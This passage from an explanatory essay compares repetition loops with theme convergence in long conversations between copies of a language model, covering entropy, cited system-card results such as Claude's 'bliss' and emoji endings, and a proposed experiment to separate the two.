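The largest gap is that the conversation studies analysed the subjects, wording and similarity of messages, but not how the next-token probabilities changed or how the outcome varied with temperature. There is good reason to expect convergence on a theme to differ from a mechanical loop in these respects. Suppose a model has written "We are the" and gives equal probability to 20 words that all continue the spiritual theme, including "universe", "dance" and "silence". The entropy is log 20, or 3.0 nats, and raising the temperature would leave the probabilities unchanged. In a loop where one word has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06 nats.

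Paraphrasing cycles have some features of both mechanical loops and convergence on a theme. The wording recurs and the model becomes more certain, as in a mechanical loop. But the cycles persisted at higher temperatures until the text became nonsense, and also when the researchers chose randomly among four prompts or rotated among four models. Editing 5% of the text after each round had a modest effect. Substituting synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycles have no shared theme, since each source sentence leads to its own pair of versions.

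A theme can also persist despite an instruction against it. In one of the informal experiments, copies of GPT-5.2 were told not to design frameworks, protocols or decision trees and were asked to have a natural conversation. They began by discussing why busy days can feel alike. By turn 22 they had built a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task, and the last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph. This was a single conversation, so it shows only that the theme can return.

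Recurrence across fresh runs doesn't by itself reliably distinguish convergence on a theme from mechanical loops, because mechanical loops can also share a tone. At one fine-tuning checkpoint, all of Olmo's conversations ended in exact cycles, many of them made of similar polite phrases.

### When a theme shrinks into a loop

Some conversations start with a theme and end in a mechanical loop. In the informal experiments, one model's conversations moved from the experience of being an AI to increasingly grand metaphors, then to goodbyes that took up 30% to 50% of the turns. The goodbyes shrank from paragraphs to sentences, then to words and single punctuation marks. The last messages included "[Rest.]" and "[Complete.]".

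Shorter messages make exact repetition much more likely, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model picks every word at random from ten that suit the theme. Two 20-word messages have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching, while two one-word messages have a 1 in 10 chance. Once the context contains a repeated message, self-reinforcement can make another copy more likely.

The chat format probably contributes, because a model's end token finishes its message but not the conversation, so every goodbye receives a reply. When Anthropic allowed copies of Claude Opus 4 to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual language, emojis and silence. Being unable to end the conversation therefore seems to be part of the cause, although shorter conversations also have less time to drift.

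In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the experiment with 200 conversations per model and found several kinds of ending:

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

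The Mythos Preview ending is a semantic loop, because the messages remain coherent but make no progress. Exchanges of single emojis are close to a mechanical loop, though the two copies may still vary the emojis. The bliss conversations could also become highly repetitive, and one transcript from Claude Opus 4 contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

A model's messages can shrink even when it isn't talking to another copy of itself. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who repeatedly sent only "hi". The model remarked on the pattern for about seven turns, then wrote serial stories, fun facts or newsletters for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emojis or "hi". Two models encouraging each other can't explain this, but copying might, since the user's messages gave the model a very short pattern to copy from the start.

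### One process or two?

These mixed cases support the view that loops and themes are the same self-reinforcement at different scales. Repeating a word makes it more probable, and repeating a subject may do the same for the subject. In reasoning models, ideas can begin to repeat before words do, which gives this view some support. But self-reinforcement explains only why a conversation stays on a subject, not why similar openings lead to procedures with GPT-5.2 and to consciousness with Claude Opus 4.

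The rival view is that a loop is a failure of prediction, while a theme reflects the character a model acquired in training. The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a version of this explanation for themes in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), where he suggests that training Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious made it "kind of a hippie", with a slight inclination to talk about spiritual matters. This inclination is undetectable in an ordinary answer but accumulates when each message builds on the last. He compares it to an image generator that had to reproduce its own picture hundreds of times, until small biases in how it drew people grew into caricature.

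A small bias can have this effect if it compounds. Suppose the chance that a message is about consciousness starts at 1%, and each turn multiplies the odds by 1.2. After 30 turns the odds have grown by a factor of 237, and the chance is 71%. If each turn multiplies the odds by only 1.05, the chance after 30 turns is just 4%. Alexander's account therefore needs feedback as well as character. Training sets the direction of the effect, and feedback determines its size.

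Differences between models are good evidence that training matters. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4 also reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though it had a specific task or role rather than an open-ended prompt.

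It is less clear whether "character" is the right word. Anthropic states that the bliss theme emerged without intentional training, and leaves open whether such patterns are personalities in a meaningful sense or just trained habits of style. The openings may also have encouraged this kind of talk, since most of them offered freedom or invited exploration. Neither Anthropic nor the informal experimenters compared them with a dry, clinical opening.

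The other half of the rival view is weaker, because a loop doesn't require a bad prediction. Thanking someone for their understanding is a reasonable reply to a polite refusal, and restating the refusal is a reasonable reply to the thanks. Each of Olmo's messages could be a good prediction of the next line even though the conversation made no progress. Its loops also consisted of phrases typical of an assistant, so training influenced the content of the loops as well as the themes.

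The researcher who ran the informal experiments suggested another explanation, that long conversations weaken the effects of assistant training and return the model to the repetitive behaviour of a base model. The exact loops of Olmo's early checkpoints are consistent with this. The calm, wordless style is harder to explain this way, because it became more common as training continued.

### A test to separate them

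One experiment could separate a loop from a theme and also test the rival explanations. It would take a conversation that has already converged and continue it from three versions of its context:

- The original text.
- A reworded text, in which another model has expressed every message differently, so that no run of four words survives from the original or recurs within the new text.
- A text with the same pattern of repetition but a new subject, for example with drainage in place of consciousness and matching changes to all related words.

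The model would continue each version 50 times for ten turns. A program would count exact repeats, and judges who didn't know which version they were reading would identify the subject.

| Context | Mechanical loop | Theme sustained by the context | Theme from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same words repeat | Subject continues | Subject continues |
| Reworded | Exact repetition stops | Subject continues | Subject continues |
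| New subject | New words repeat | New subject continues | Original subject returns |

The reworded version distinguishes loops from themes, and the new subject distinguishes between the two explanations of a theme. A mixture of causes would give intermediate results. With 50 continuations, a measured share has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so the test would detect only large differences. The rewording model might also introduce patterns of its own. The researchers could check for this by rewording conversations that had not converged.

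None of the four studies included this test. Running it at turns 10, 20 and 30 of a conversation in which the goodbyes get shorter would show when the exchange shifts from converging on a theme to behaving like a loop.
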